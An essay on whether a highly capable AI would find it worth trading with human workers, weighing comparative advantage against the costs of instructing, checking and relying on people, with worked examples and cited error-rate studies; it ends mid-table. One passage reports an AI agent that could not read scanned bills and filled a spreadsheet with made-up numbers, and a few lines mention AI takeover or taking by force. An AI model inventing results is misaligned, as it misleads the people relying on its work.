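# Monitoring, Verification and Reliability Costs as Barriers to Trade Between AI and Humans

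## What is the objection, and which argument does it answer?

Discussions of the risks of advanced AI often ask what a machine far more capable than any person would want from people. One hopeful answer is that it would want to trade. People and firms of very unequal ability do business with each other every day, so a superior AI might hire humans or buy from them instead of pushing them aside. The usual objection is that "we don't trade with ants."

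The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) took the retort literally and asked why people do not trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase off other insects or carry glue into cracks. Grace also priced a job at which ants have little natural advantage, sweeping the floor of a small cafeteria. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food, which costs around $3 in sugar. She raised the wage to $5 to draw the ants away from foraging. She based their output on meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. Three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot is about 70 grams a day, and she guessed that the diners drop less than a bread roll's worth of crumbs, or about 50 grams. Human cleaners in the United States cost about $35 an hour, so on these rough figures the ants would be much cheaper.

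Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. People cannot explain the job or tell the ants they would be paid, and an ant may lack the memory to keep a commitment it made five minutes ago. AI systems and humans can both talk, so they would not face the same communication problem. An AI's concepts might be far more advanced than human ones, but Grace doubts that this matters much, because even a crude bargain, such as ants leaving a house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. She concedes that people will at some point be less useful to AI systems than talking ants would be to people.

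But the cafeteria calculation counts only wages and crumbs, not the time of the person who shows the colony which floor to clean, checks the work, and deals with ants that wander into the kitchen. If a human sweeper would need one hour, the ants save $30, which buys about 50 minutes of a person's time at the sweeper's rate. A manager who spends an hour a day on the colony loses money, even if the ants speak perfect English. The objection applies the same reasoning with humans in the ants' place and an AI in the manager's. Human workers are slow, make mistakes, and take effort to instruct and check, so hiring them could cost more than it saves even when communication is perfect. The objection is about whether voluntary trade would be profitable. Whether a powerful AI would take by force what it could buy is a separate question.

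### The terms, at a party

Suppose a translator earns $60 an hour and has as much work as she wants. She could clean her house in two hours, but her opportunity cost, meaning the value of the best thing she gives up to clean, is $120 of translating. A cleaner would need three hours, and the lowest pay he would accept for the job, his reservation wage, is $70. Any price between $70 and $120 leaves both of them better off than if she cleaned the house herself, and the $50 difference is their gains from trade. She has an absolute advantage in cleaning because she does it with fewer resources (two hours rather than three), but it still makes sense to hire him.

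Making and carrying out the exchange also has costs beyond the price, which economists call transaction costs. She has to find him and agree on a fee. She then has to instruct him in enough detail that he can do the job, including which glasses are crystal, where the recycling goes, and that the half-finished jigsaw on the dining table is not rubbish. Monitoring is watching how he works, and verification is checking whether the finished work is correct. How much of either she needs depends on his reliability, meaning how often he delivers what he agreed to, correct and on time. Handling costs are the costs of instructing, monitoring, checking and correcting him. If these tasks take half an hour of her time, they cost her $30, which leaves $20 of the $50.

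A firm faces the same choice, known as "make or buy", when it decides whether to do a task with its own staff or contract it out. Economists call the translator the principal, who wants the work done, and the cleaner the agent, whom she hires to do it. If she goes out for the afternoon, he may skip the floor behind the sofa. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency of a hired party to do less or worse work when nobody can fully observe it.

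### Comparative advantage

The economic case for hoping to trade with a superior AI rests on comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less of other tasks than it would for someone else, and they can have one while being worse at every task. David Ricardo formalized the idea in 1817, and Econlib, an economics website, ranks it among the most powerful results in the field. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* retells Ricardo's example of England and Portugal in hours of work. Without trade, England needs 220 hours to make one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs fewer hours than England for either good. If England instead makes two units of cloth and trades one for a unit of Portuguese wine, it gets both goods for 200 hours, and Portugal saves hours too.

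The same holds for an AI and a human who can each draft designs and inspect building sites. The rates here are invented.

| | Designs per hour | Inspections per hour | Designs given up for one inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Human | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI drafts designs a hundred times as fast as the human and carries out inspections ten times as fast. In an eight-hour day, the human could draft 8 designs or carry out 40 inspections. Say the AI gives the human one design for each of 40 inspections. Those inspections would have taken the AI 48 minutes, enough time to draft 80 designs. It gives 40 of these to the human and keeps 40. The human ends the day with 40 designs instead of the 8 they could have drafted alone, and together the two have 72 more designs than they would have had without the trade.

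This result still holds if the AI improves. The human's comparative advantage vanishes only if the ratios in the last column match exactly, and there is no particular reason why they should. If the AI became a thousand times faster at both tasks, it would still give up two designs for each inspection it did. But a whole day of human inspections would then save the AI just under three seconds, and any time it spent explaining the job or checking the reports would reduce that saving.

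Lawyers do a good deal of their own typing, and highly paid executives write their own emails, because they can send a message in less time than it takes to explain it to an assistant, wait for the draft and read it over. A common classroom example leaves out that time. In it, a lawyer who types twice as fast as any assistant should still leave the typing to one, because an hour of legal work brings in more than an assistant costs.

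### Where the objection came from

A commenter made most of this objection, though without numbers, in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early argument about AI risk took place. Someone had suggested that a sufficiently clever AI would understand comparative advantage. The commenter replied that Ricardo's law tacitly assumes, among other things, that transaction costs are smaller than the gains from trade. A superintelligence, the commenter argued, might use more resources sending a request to slow-thinking humans and receiving the result, possibly with some of its processes idle meanwhile, than doing the job itself. The point about idle processes is the weakest part of the argument, since an AI could presumably work on something else while it waits, as a person does after emailing a contractor.

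The economist Noah Smith brought the optimistic case to a wider audience in 2024. He accepted that AI may become better than humans at every task but still thought it possible, perhaps likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs. He argued that some constraint, such as the supply of chips, will limit the number of AIs. The AIs will be busy with the most valuable work, and humans will do the rest.

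Steve Newman replied the same year in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He objected that "transactional overhead" would rule out many trades, because an AI would finish many jobs in less time than it takes to explain them to a person, even before counting the time spent finding the right person and settling a price. He also argued that a low wage does not make up for a worse surgeon or van driver, because the job puts a patient or a van full of goods at risk. He added that the jobs left to humans might change too quickly for people to keep up. One of Smith's readers went further and guessed that human jobs would become for an AI what doing up a zip is for a person, a task so small that arranging for help takes far more effort than doing it.

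A reader of Newman's essay argued that opportunity cost solves this problem. If every available AI is working on fusion power or curing disease, then diverting one to a human-sized job is very expensive, and a clumsy human with a lot of overhead is still cheaper. This seems right when a person does the hiring and explaining, which is the situation Smith and Newman mostly have in mind. It is much less convincing when the AI is the employer, because instructing and checking a human also takes the AI's time away from fusion. As that time becomes more valuable, so do both the time the AI saves by handing work over and the time it spends doing so.

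The argument from comparative advantage is still in use. Charles Dillon wrote *On Comparative Advantage & AGI* in December 2025, after Seb Krier of Google DeepMind posted about a tool on the subject. Dillon argued that comparative advantage alone cannot guarantee that people flourish once AI matches human abilities in every area. This worry is different from the one about handling costs, because a job can be worth offering and still pay too little to live on.

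### The comments under Grace's post

Grace's post drew more than a hundred comments on LessWrong, and several of them went straight for the step from "we can talk" to "we can trade". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of the view that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, listed four conditions for trade with ant colonies:

1. People could communicate with the colonies cheaply.
2. The colonies kept their bargains.
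3. People could find some useful class of tasks that the colonies would do reliably.
4. People could not build a technology that did the same tasks with fewer resources, for instance by engineering ants that eat less.

Yudkowsky rests the case against human-AI trade on the last condition. He imagines a version of the film *The Matrix* in which the machines pay humans to pedal generators. Humans would understand the offer, and some would take it. But he thinks the scheme fails because pedaling humans are a poor way to make electricity, and that the same is true of anything else a human can do.

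Other readers kept to the cafeteria example. One imagined ants that could answer "Sure thing, human" and asked whether they could plan the cleaning, judge when the floor was clean enough, or work out where to put the crumbs if the janitor had moved the bin. These tasks require reasoning as well as language, so better language alone would not be enough. The same worry applies to people if an AI wants work done whose purpose they cannot understand, since they would also fail to adjust when circumstances changed.

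Another commenter compared AI with human workers, saying that it may be worth hiring a cleaner of low ability for routine tasks, but not telling that cleaner to tidy up after a large event and report back when it is done. The same commenter was not supervising ten master's students either, and did not think it would make a difference if all ten were smarter than the commenter. Low ability is therefore not the only obstacle to delegating work. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern similarly observes that very capable helpers, human or artificial, often save nobody any time because of overhead, friction and missing context. Gwern suggests imagining handing the work to a general intelligence with amnesia, by email only.

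One reader doubted that an army of intelligent ants could ever be an employee, sitting in meetings and guessing at what colleagues vaguely wanted. A commenter who signs as kjz gave a good reply, proposing to treat the ants as a contract research organization, a firm that carries out experiments to order. A drug company can have such a firm synthesize a list of compounds without revealing which disease it hopes to treat. The contractor needs a precise order and very little else. This narrows the objection considerably, because it removes most of the cost of sharing context. But the drug company still has to verify that it received the right compounds, and it is unclear how much of what an AI might want from people would fit into such an order.

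### Three claims that people run together

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating different complaints about humans as trading partners. One is that humans cannot be given instructions. Grace is right to dismiss this, because people can follow instructions even though ants cannot. The remaining questions are how long it takes to instruct people and how many tasks need an understanding they lack.

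The reliability objection is that a worker can understand an instruction and still not carry it out. One commenter on Grace's post expected that ants who had agreed to leave a house would be back within a week. Another argued that if even 1 percent of humans chose to smash the robots instead of working with them, the cost of guarding against that group could make humans not worth hiring. Gwern, also commenting there, pointed to animals that understand payment and exchange well enough. A research chimpanzee costs more than $20,000 a year to keep, and no service it could sell would cover both that expense and the risk that it attacks its keeper. Being able to talk to the chimpanzee would presumably help somewhat, but a principal who cannot rely on an agent has to monitor it and check its work, so low reliability becomes a handling cost.

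Yudkowsky's point about cheaper technology is a third objection, and it would hold even if humans always obeyed and never made errors. (The 2010 LessWrong commenter gave a darker version, in which the AI builds a better partner out of the humans' own matter, but that is no longer trade.) Comparative advantage answers Yudkowsky's point only in part. As long as capable machines are scarce and each has more valuable work to do, a human who is worse than the machines still has work. But if the AI can add machines cheaply, it will compare the cost of one more machine with the cost of one more human, which is the reservation wage plus the handling costs. A machine that costs more than the wage alone may still cost less than the wage plus supervision.

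## When do the costs of dealing with a worker exceed the gains?

Suppose an AI has a task that it could do itself in d hours. An hour of its time is worth P, the value of the best other thing it could do in that hour, so doing the task itself costs Pd. If it hires a person instead, it spends h hours of its own time instructing them and checking the work, at a cost of Ph. It also pays at least w, the person's reservation wage for the task, and bears an expected loss, E, from errors and delay. Hiring pays only if Pd is greater than Ph + w + E. Subtracting Ph from both sides gives the condition:

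P(d − h) > w + E

The left side is the value of the AI time that hiring frees, and the right side is what the AI pays or risks to free it. The difference is the gain from trade, which the two parties can divide by setting a wage above w. The same condition applies to the translator and her cleaner. Hiring him frees $90 of her time for a wage of $70, so the gain is $20, as before, if he makes no mistakes.

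The handling time h counts only the AI's own working time, not the hours the person takes, because the AI can do something else while it waits. Any harm from a late result belongs in E, which is an average over many jobs. If a worker botches one job in twenty, at a cost of $80 each time, and the worker's slowness costs another $1 per job, E is $5.

### When a lower wage doesn't help

If h is at least as large as d, the left side is zero or negative, so no wage is low enough. The AI would turn down even a volunteer, because explaining and checking the job would take at least as long as doing it. Similarly, a parent can often make pancakes faster alone than with a four-year-old's help.

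If h is smaller than d, hiring frees some AI time, but it is worthwhile only if AI time is scarce enough that P exceeds (w + E)/(d − h). The table covers a job for which a person wants $20 and the expected loss is $5.

| AI time to do the task | AI time to instruct and check | AI time freed | Hiring pays if an hour of AI time is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 seconds | over $2,250 |
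| 30 seconds | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | over $9,000 |
| 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | over $4,500 |
| 20 seconds | 20 seconds | none | never |

In the top row, hiring frees 40 seconds, or one ninetieth of an hour, so an hour of the AI's time has to be worth more than 90 times $25, or $2,250. If the AI then halves the time it needs for the task but still takes 20 seconds to deal with the person, the required value quadruples. If it halves both times, the required value only doubles. The required value rises steeply as the two times approach each other. An AI that needs 21 seconds for the task and 20 to deal with the person would have to value its time at more than $90,000 an hour.

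If the person worked for free, only the $5 of expected losses would remain. The dollar figures in the table would fall to a fifth of their size, but the last row would still be "never".

Errors can also reduce the time that hiring frees. If the AI has to redo a quarter of the jobs itself, hiring someone for a 60-second task frees an average of 45 seconds, or 25 after subtracting handling time. The required value of an hour then rises from $2,250 to $3,600, even if E stays at $5. If the AI has to redo two thirds of the jobs, hiring frees no time, so an unreliable worker can fail the condition in the same way as one who takes too long to instruct.

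### When a cheaper machine can do the job

Pd is the right comparison only if the AI's best alternative to hiring is to do the task itself. If a cheaper machine can do it, the cost of using that machine replaces Pd. Suppose an hour of AI time is worth $9,000, the task takes the AI 30 seconds, and instructing and checking a person takes it 10 seconds. Doing the task costs the AI $75. Hiring the person costs $50, made up of $25 in AI time and $25 in wages and errors. A simple machine that does the task for $40 is cheaper than either. If the machine costs less than $25, it is cheaper than the person even if they need no instructions or checking.

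Multiplication is an extreme case. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* estimates that a person takes about a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, while a smartphone can do about 500 billion such multiplications in that minute, using electricity that costs about 5,000 times less than the person's time. Nobody will hire a person to multiply, however busy the most advanced AI systems are, because the phone is available to do it. A higher value of AI time doesn't help the person, because it raises the cost of dealing with them without raising the cost of the phone.

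### Is AI time too valuable to spend on ordinary work?

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) argues that human jobs will survive because P will be very high. He imagines a unit of computing power that could produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Although the AI is five times as good a doctor, society does better if the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient. Smith adds that cheaper chips won't change this, because a richer society will find more valuable uses for AI, and the opportunity cost of using it for ordinary work will rise "without limit".

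This is a good answer to the claim that human wages will be too high for anyone to pay. If hiring frees any time, a high enough P makes that time worth more than any given wage and loss from errors combined. But P also multiplies the handling time. Rearranged, the condition is h < d − (w + E)/P. As P grows, (w + E)/P approaches zero, but however high P is, handling a person must still take less time than doing the task.

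The reason AI time becomes more valuable also matters. If an hour is worth more because the AI gets more done in it, d falls as P rises. Suppose an AI's time is initially worth $4,500 an hour, and it needs 60 seconds to do a task or 20 seconds to handle a person who does it. Doing the task itself costs the AI $75. Hiring a person costs $25 in handling and $25 in wages and errors, which saves $25.

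If the AI becomes twice as fast at everything, an hour of its time is worth $9,000. The task now takes it 30 seconds and still costs $75, and the wage and errors still come to $25. But 20 seconds of handling now costs $50, so hiring saves nothing. At three times the original speed, handling alone costs $75 and hiring loses $25. Comparative advantage explains why the task still costs the AI $75, but it doesn't keep the handling cost down. If doubling the AI's speed also cut handling to 10 seconds, hiring would still save $25, so the defence from comparative advantage depends on whether instructing and checking people speeds up along with the AI.

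An employer whose time is expensive can check less. Suppose the AI spends 10 of the 20 seconds checking, and skipping the check raises the expected loss from $5 to $20. When the AI's time is worth $4,500 an hour, the check costs $12.50 and prevents $15 of losses, so it is worth doing. At double speed, the AI's time is worth $9,000 an hour and the check costs $25, so the AI should skip it. Hiring then saves $10, whereas with the check it would save nothing. At triple speed, hiring loses $2.50 even without the check, because the instructions still take 10 seconds. Checking less therefore keeps human workers worth hiring for somewhat longer as the AI gets faster, but it lets more mistakes through.

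*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models the reverse case, in which people decide whether to delegate work to an AI. Each worker chooses how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking, and each extra bit of checking is more burdensome than the last. For a given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice tends to be delegating all of it or none. A small change in the ability of the worker or the AI can therefore abruptly switch the worker between no delegation, delegation with checks and delegation without them.

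The same logic applies when the AI does the hiring. If an AI takes slightly longer to do a task than to delegate it, and its time is valuable enough, it might hire people for every job of that kind. If it then became slightly faster at the task, it might hire nobody. Jobs differ, so total employment would presumably fall more gradually than employment in any one task.

Smith's own figures imply a tighter limit. The AI in his example would not see the patient itself, because the appointment is worth $1,000 and its hour is worth $2,000. The patient goes without unless the AI hires the human doctor, so hiring produces $200 of value, not $2,000. If the doctor wants $100, the remaining $100 covers three minutes of the AI's time. The AI is better off not hiring if instructing and checking the doctor takes longer than that. If the AI's hour were worth $20,000 and hiring still produced $200, the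 limit would be 18 seconds.

Smith expects appointments to become more valuable in a rich world, and he imagines wealthy people paying $2,000 for one. A higher value alone would increase the allowance, but if the appointment, the doctor's wage and the AI's hour all become ten times as valuable, the allowance is still three minutes. The limit disappears if the patient books the doctor directly, because the AI then spends no time on the arrangement. Smith's argument is therefore stronger for people who work for each other while the AI does other work than for people who hope to work for the AI.

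### Will AI time stay scarce?

The defence also needs P to stay high. When Smith reposted the essay two years later, he stressed that he had never called human jobs guaranteed. They depend on a limit that applies to AI but not to humans, such as the supply of chips or restrictions on the energy and land that data centers can use. Scarce energy alone would not be enough, because people need energy too, and AI owners could bid up its price until people could not afford food. Smith thinks computing power may stay scarce for other reasons, and cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years.

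In *Conversation with Noah Smith*, Steve Newman pressed Smith on why the shortage would last. He asked why an overlord who cared only about material wealth would feed and house inefficient human workers when it could put the same resources into more chip factories. Even if each new generation of factory costs more, he argued, the world could keep building the previous generation, and Smith agreed. They concluded that if some natural limit holds back the supply of AI, comparative advantage applies and there should be plenty of work for people, and that governments could get the same result by capping the energy that goes to data centers. Newman did not expect a serious natural limit.

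One of Smith's readers described what happens if nothing limits the number of AI copies. If a copy costs one cent an hour to run, its owners will first set copies to trading stocks, which might earn $1,000 an hour. As they add traders, the profit from one more falls, until another AI doctor earns more than another AI trader. The owners keep adding copies until one more of either earns only a cent an hour. A person could then compete only by charging less than a cent an hour.

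A cap on data centers would prevent this by keeping AI time scarce. But the scarcer an AI's time is, the more it gives up by supervising people, so a cap protects only workers whom the AI can instruct and supervise in less time than it would need to do the work itself. Newman and Smith agreed that comparative advantage would leave "plenty of work for people" under a cap. That claim is too strong for work done for an AI, unless instructing and supervising people takes little of the AI's time.

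### Costs that take a share of the goods

So far the handling cost has been an amount of time per task. Economists who study shipping often assume instead that a share t of every shipment never arrives. The equivalent for hired work might be a fixed proportion of reports that turn out to be useless.

Take two parties who barter designs for inspections. The AI gives up a designs for each inspection it does itself, and the human gives up b. The human sends one inspection, of which 1 − t arrives. This saves the AI a(1 − t) designs, so that is the most it will send in return. The return shipment shrinks by the same proportion, and the human receives a(1 − t)² designs. The human gains only if this is more than b, so trade survives if

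a/b > 1/(1 − t)²

If the ratio of the two opportunity costs is 4, both sides can gain from trade despite losing up to half of each shipment. In the earlier example, the AI gave up 2 designs per inspection and the human 0.2, a ratio of 10, so trade can tolerate losses of up to about 68 percent. Suppose half of each shipment is lost. The human does 40 inspections in a day, of which 20 are usable. Those 20 free the AI to produce 40 more designs. If it sends all 40 to the human, 20 are usable. The human could have drafted only 8 alone, so there is still a gain to share.

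The AI is 100 times as fast as the human at drafting designs and 10 times as fast at inspections, and dividing the first lead by the second gives the ratio of 10. Only this ratio matters, not the overall size of the lead, just as when nothing was wasted. An AI that was a million times as fast at designs and a hundred thousand times as fast at inspections would have as much reason to trade.

If dealing with a human takes a fixed amount of time per task, however small, a fast enough AI will gain nothing by hiring one. The AI in this example takes 72 seconds to do an inspection. If dealing with the human takes a minute per inspection, hiring saves the AI 12 seconds. An AI twice as fast would need only 36 seconds, so it would be quicker to do the inspection itself. Some people say that an AI's lead will be too big for trade, and others reply that the size of the lead is irrelevant. The two sides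 are often assuming different kinds of cost. The reply is correct when dealing with the human uses up a share of the goods or of the time the task would take, but not when it takes a fixed time per task.

### What trade costs keep out of trade

Proportional costs still stop some trades. *Comparative Advantage, Trade, and Payments in a Ricardian Model* (Dornbusch, Fischer and Samuelson, 1977) shows which ones, using two countries that can each make a continuous range of goods. It ranks the goods by how productive home workers are at making them relative to foreign workers. Without trade costs, each good is cheaper to make in one of the two countries, and the relative wage sets the dividing line in the ranking. If home workers earn twice as much as foreign workers, the home country makes the goods at which its workers are more than twice as productive and imports the rest.

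Now suppose that only 80 percent of each shipment arrives. The home country can export a good only if its workers are more than 2.5 times as productive as foreign workers at making it, since it has to make up for the goods lost on the way. It imports a good only if they are less than 1.6 times as productive. Each country makes the goods in between for itself. The top of this band is about 1.56 times the bottom, or 1/(0.8)², the same squared term as in the barter example. Higher costs widen the band, and the first trades to stop are those in which neither side has much of a comparative advantage. Goods at the two ends of the ranking are still traded.

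Their model also supports the optimists on uniform progress. When the foreign country becomes more productive at everything by the same proportion, the home country loses some industries and its wage falls relative to the foreign one. But its real income rises, because import prices fall by more than its relative wage. If the two countries instead come to need exactly the same labor for every good, the gains from trade disappear. But labor is the model's only input, so the two countries never bid against each other for land or energy, which is the danger Smith and Newman discussed.

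### How large trade costs are in practice

Anderson and van Wincoop (2004), in *Trade Costs*, roughly estimate that getting a typical good from a foreign factory to a buyer in a rich country costs 170 percent as much as making it. They add 21 percent for transport, 44 percent for barriers at the border and 55 percent for wholesale and retail distribution, which compound to bring the total, including production, to 2.7 times the production cost. In one of their examples, a Barbie doll that cost $1 to make sold for about $10 in the United States.

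Shops and warehouses also add to the price of goods made at home, so the decision to import depends mainly on transport and border costs. Together these come to 74 percent, equivalent to losing about 43 percent of each shipment. If two countries faced this cost in both directions, the barter formula implies that their opportunity costs would have to differ by a factor of about three for them to gain from trade.

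Some of these costs resemble the costs of dealing with a worker. The transport figure includes 9 percent for the time goods spend in transit. The border figure includes about 7 percent for language differences and 6 percent for information costs, compared with 8 percent for tariffs and other trade policy. Anderson and van Wincoop call this breakdown extremely rough and say nobody can directly measure the costs of information and of enforcing contracts.

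More recent figures are similar. The World Trade Organization (WTO) infers trade costs by comparing how much countries trade with each other and how much they trade at home. On this measure, trading internationally in 2022 cost on average three times as much as trading domestically. Costs have fallen since 1995, most of all for services that firms can deliver online, such as business and professional work. Regulations, mandatory standards and similar measures now account for most trade costs, according to *Global Trade Update (May 2026)* (2026) from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. Despite these costs, world trade in goods and services reached $34.65 trillion in 2025, 7 percent more than the year before, according to the WTO (2026).

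High costs therefore don't prove that trade will stop. But trade statistics leave out the deals that handling costs prevented. Quoting costs as percentages also hides the fact that many of them don't depend on a good's value. Anderson and van Wincoop note that transport costs are proportionally lower for goods that are valuable for their weight. It makes sense to fly a watch across an ocean, but a builder gets gravel from a nearby quarry, because a ton of gravel costs as much to move as a ton of watches and is worth far less.

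A single human inspection saves a very fast AI little time, so it helps to spread the time spent dealing with the human over many inspections. If the AI became a thousand times faster, an inspection would take it 0.072 seconds. A minute spent instructing and checking the human would then have to yield at least 834 inspections to free any of the AI's time. At 40 inspections a day, that would take about 21 working days, so the AI could spend only about one minute a month on each inspector, even before counting wages.

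## How slow, error-prone and costly to check are human workers?

The examples so far used invented times and error rates. Researchers have measured many real ones, but mostly for people who work for other people or use AI as a helper. An AI employer might instruct and check people faster than a human manager can, so these figures are only a starting point.

### Speed

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, hired 48 people through the freelancing site Upwork to do 16 computer tasks, such as analyzing stock data or designing a company's web page. They gave the same tasks to four AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out a job over many steps. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3 percent less time. People charged an average of $24.79 per task, while the two agents that the researchers could price cost $0.94 and $2.39.

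The agents also failed more often, with success rates 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the humans'. One agent couldn't read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet. An employer could have run even the more expensive agent ten times for the price of one person, but the extra runs only help if the employer can tell real results from invented ones.

Newer agents come closer to human quality. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on eight building-engineering projects that engineers had already completed, such as predicting how many people would be in a building the next day. An agent's run took 9 minutes and cost $0.58 on average, while the engineers reported spending 8 to 160 hours per project. The agents scored 78 out of 100 and the engineers 84. Only 79 percent of the agents' runs met every requirement, compared with 100 percent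 for the engineers. This comparison favors the engineers, because the test included only projects in which the engineer's own result had passed.

Accounting work shows a similar gap. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), agents took a median of 7 to 12 minutes on audit tasks that would take an auditor an estimated 2 to 12 hours, not counting senior review and corrections. The gap is somewhat smaller when the human also uses AI. In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran an openly available model on 220 tasks from GDPval, a collection of professional work from 44 occupations. Where the model's output was at least as good as that of an expert using AI, the model took about 84 percent less time.

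An AI can do other work while a person works, so the more important number in the engineering test is the nine minutes the AI itself takes, which is the most time it could save by hiring someone. Suppose an engineer wants $50 an hour for the shortest of these projects, or $400 in all. Even with no instructions needed and no mistakes, hiring would pay only if an hour of the AI's time were worth more than about $2,700. If handling took three minutes of the AI's time, the figure would rise to $4,000. The agents in this test cost less than $4 an hour to run. At that price, the time saved hardly matters, and the reason to hire an engineer is that a fifth of the agents' runs fail.

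All of these comparisons involve computer work. An AI without a robot cannot climb onto a roof to inspect a fan, so a roofer's slowness is much less of a disadvantage.

### Errors

People make few mistakes per step. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports a usual rate of 1 to 5 errors per hundred simple but nontrivial actions, such as writing or calculating. Four large collections of company data show 1.9 to 3.7 errors per hundred lines of code. In 14 laboratory studies, people building spreadsheets made errors in 3.9 percent of cells.

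These rates matter more when one step depends on another. If each cell in a spreadsheet has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a result that depends on 25 cells has a 40 percent chance of containing an error, and one that depends on 100 cells has an 87 percent chance. Inspectors who spent days on each of 85 spreadsheets in actual use found errors in 94 percent of them, though that figure does not measure how serious the errors were.

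The error rate also depends on what counts as one error. *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) describes an audit of 50 working spreadsheets in which 1.79 percent of 270,722 formulas were wrong. A typical mistake affected about ten cells, so the auditors found roughly 480 separate mistakes, or one for every 560 formulas.

Data entry is more accurate. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled studies published up to 2008. When one person typed data from a form, 0.29 percent of fields were wrong. When people extracted the data from medical records, the rate was 6.57 percent, presumably because they had to find and interpret the data before copying it. Even a low error rate can leave many records with a mistake if each record has many entries. At one of the four sites in *Development of a data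 collection and management system in West Africa*, clerks got 2.12 percent of entries wrong, but 44 percent of the patients' records contained at least one error.

Safety engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely a person is to fail at a given action under given conditions. They often treat a probability above 1 in 1,000 as a cause for concern. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies* assigns a 24 percent probability to errors in issuing an emergency advisory that several agencies have to coordinate, although this is a model input, not a count of real failures. In an older set of estimates that Panko reproduces, moderately high stress multiplies error rates on tasks involving diagnosis and decisions by five for skilled workers and by ten for novices.

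Machines can be far more reliable than the people who look after them. For one laboratory accident, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* gives an estimate that a person is about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan is to fail.

This pattern is a problem for people who hope to work for an AI. People are most reliable at familiar, routine work, which is also the easiest to automate, and least reliable in unfamiliar and urgent situations, where an AI might have more use for their help.

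### Instructions and training

Jiang and colleagues also measured how hard it is to explain a job. They asked each contributor to describe a project as if handing it to a colleague, and none of the eight descriptions was complete. On seven of the projects, agents succeeded 5 percent of the time when working from these descriptions and 76 percent of the time when working from clarified versions. Many of the failures were mundane, such as delivering one combined file when the job required seven daily ones.

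Writing clear instructions took the contributor a median of 65 minutes and 16 rounds of questions. Some of this work went into scoring rules, which an ordinary employer might not need, and a human colleague might have guessed more of what was missing. An hour is also short compared with the 8 to 160 hours a person needs to do the job. But an AI that could do the job in nine minutes would save time by delegating it only if writing the instructions and answering the worker's questions took less than nine minutes.

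New workers also take time to become reliable. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* found that the error rates of data-entry staff in a Philippine vaccine trial took six to seven months to stabilize. Panko also reports that error rates stop falling much after about six months, and that inexperienced people typically make about twice as many errors as experienced ones. An AI that hires someone for a single task therefore gets a novice's error rate, unless the person learned the job elsewhere. This gives some weight to Steve Newman's worry that the jobs left to humans might change too quickly for people to keep up, because workers in a job that changes every few months would never become experienced.

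Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. The existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers, and someone has to divide up the work again. The number of pairs who might need to talk also grows faster than the team, from 10 pairs among five people to 45 among ten. Brooks's argument is about work in which each part depends on the others. It doesn't apply to independent tasks, such as when an AI hires a thousand people to each photograph a different bridge.

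### Checking the result

People are worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) puts people's accuracy at 95 to 98 percent when they fill in spreadsheet cells, but at 50 to 80 percent when they look for errors. In Panko's experiment, people working alone found 63 percent of the errors in a spreadsheet, and teams of three found 83 percent. If each person had a 63 percent chance of finding each error, three people working independently would have found 95 percent between them. Extra checkers help less than that because some errors are hard for everyone to see.

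Checking still usually takes less time than doing the work. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reports that in GDPval a review took about 109 minutes and the task itself 404. This counts against the strongest version of the objection. If an AI could also check work in about a quarter of the time it would need to do the work itself, hiring people would often save it time, provided the instructions were short.

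Lijo also works out when checking is worthwhile. In one example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an existing defect. Fixing it then takes ten minutes, compared with 600 later, so finding it early saves 590 minutes. If q is the share of jobs with a defect, the first minute of checking has about a q/5 chance of finding one, so it saves about 590 × q/5 minutes on average. This is more than the minute spent only if more than about 0.85 percent of jobs have a defect. Most spreadsheets would be well over this threshold.

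An employer who wants to stop checking a worker's jobs has to establish first that the worker is good enough. To be 95 percent confident that the worker's defect rate is below 0.85 percent, the employer would have to check 352 jobs and find no defects. At one job per working day, that would take nearly a year and a half.

An AI can also misjudge how much to check. Lijo had one AI review short briefs drafted by another, each containing nine figures. When told the drafter's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When told that the drafter erred a tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of the briefs. An AI that overestimated the accuracy of its human workers might also check too little.

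### Buying the same answer several times

On sites such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), people do small online tasks for small payments. A buyer who cannot easily check an answer can ask several workers the same question and go with the majority. Suppose five workers each have a 70 percent chance of being right on a question with two possible answers. All five are right 16.8 percent of the time, exactly four are right 36.0 percent of the time, and exactly three are right 30.9 percent of the time. The majority is therefore right about 84 percent of the time, and the buyer pays five times as much as for a single answer.

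| Chance that each worker is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 79% |
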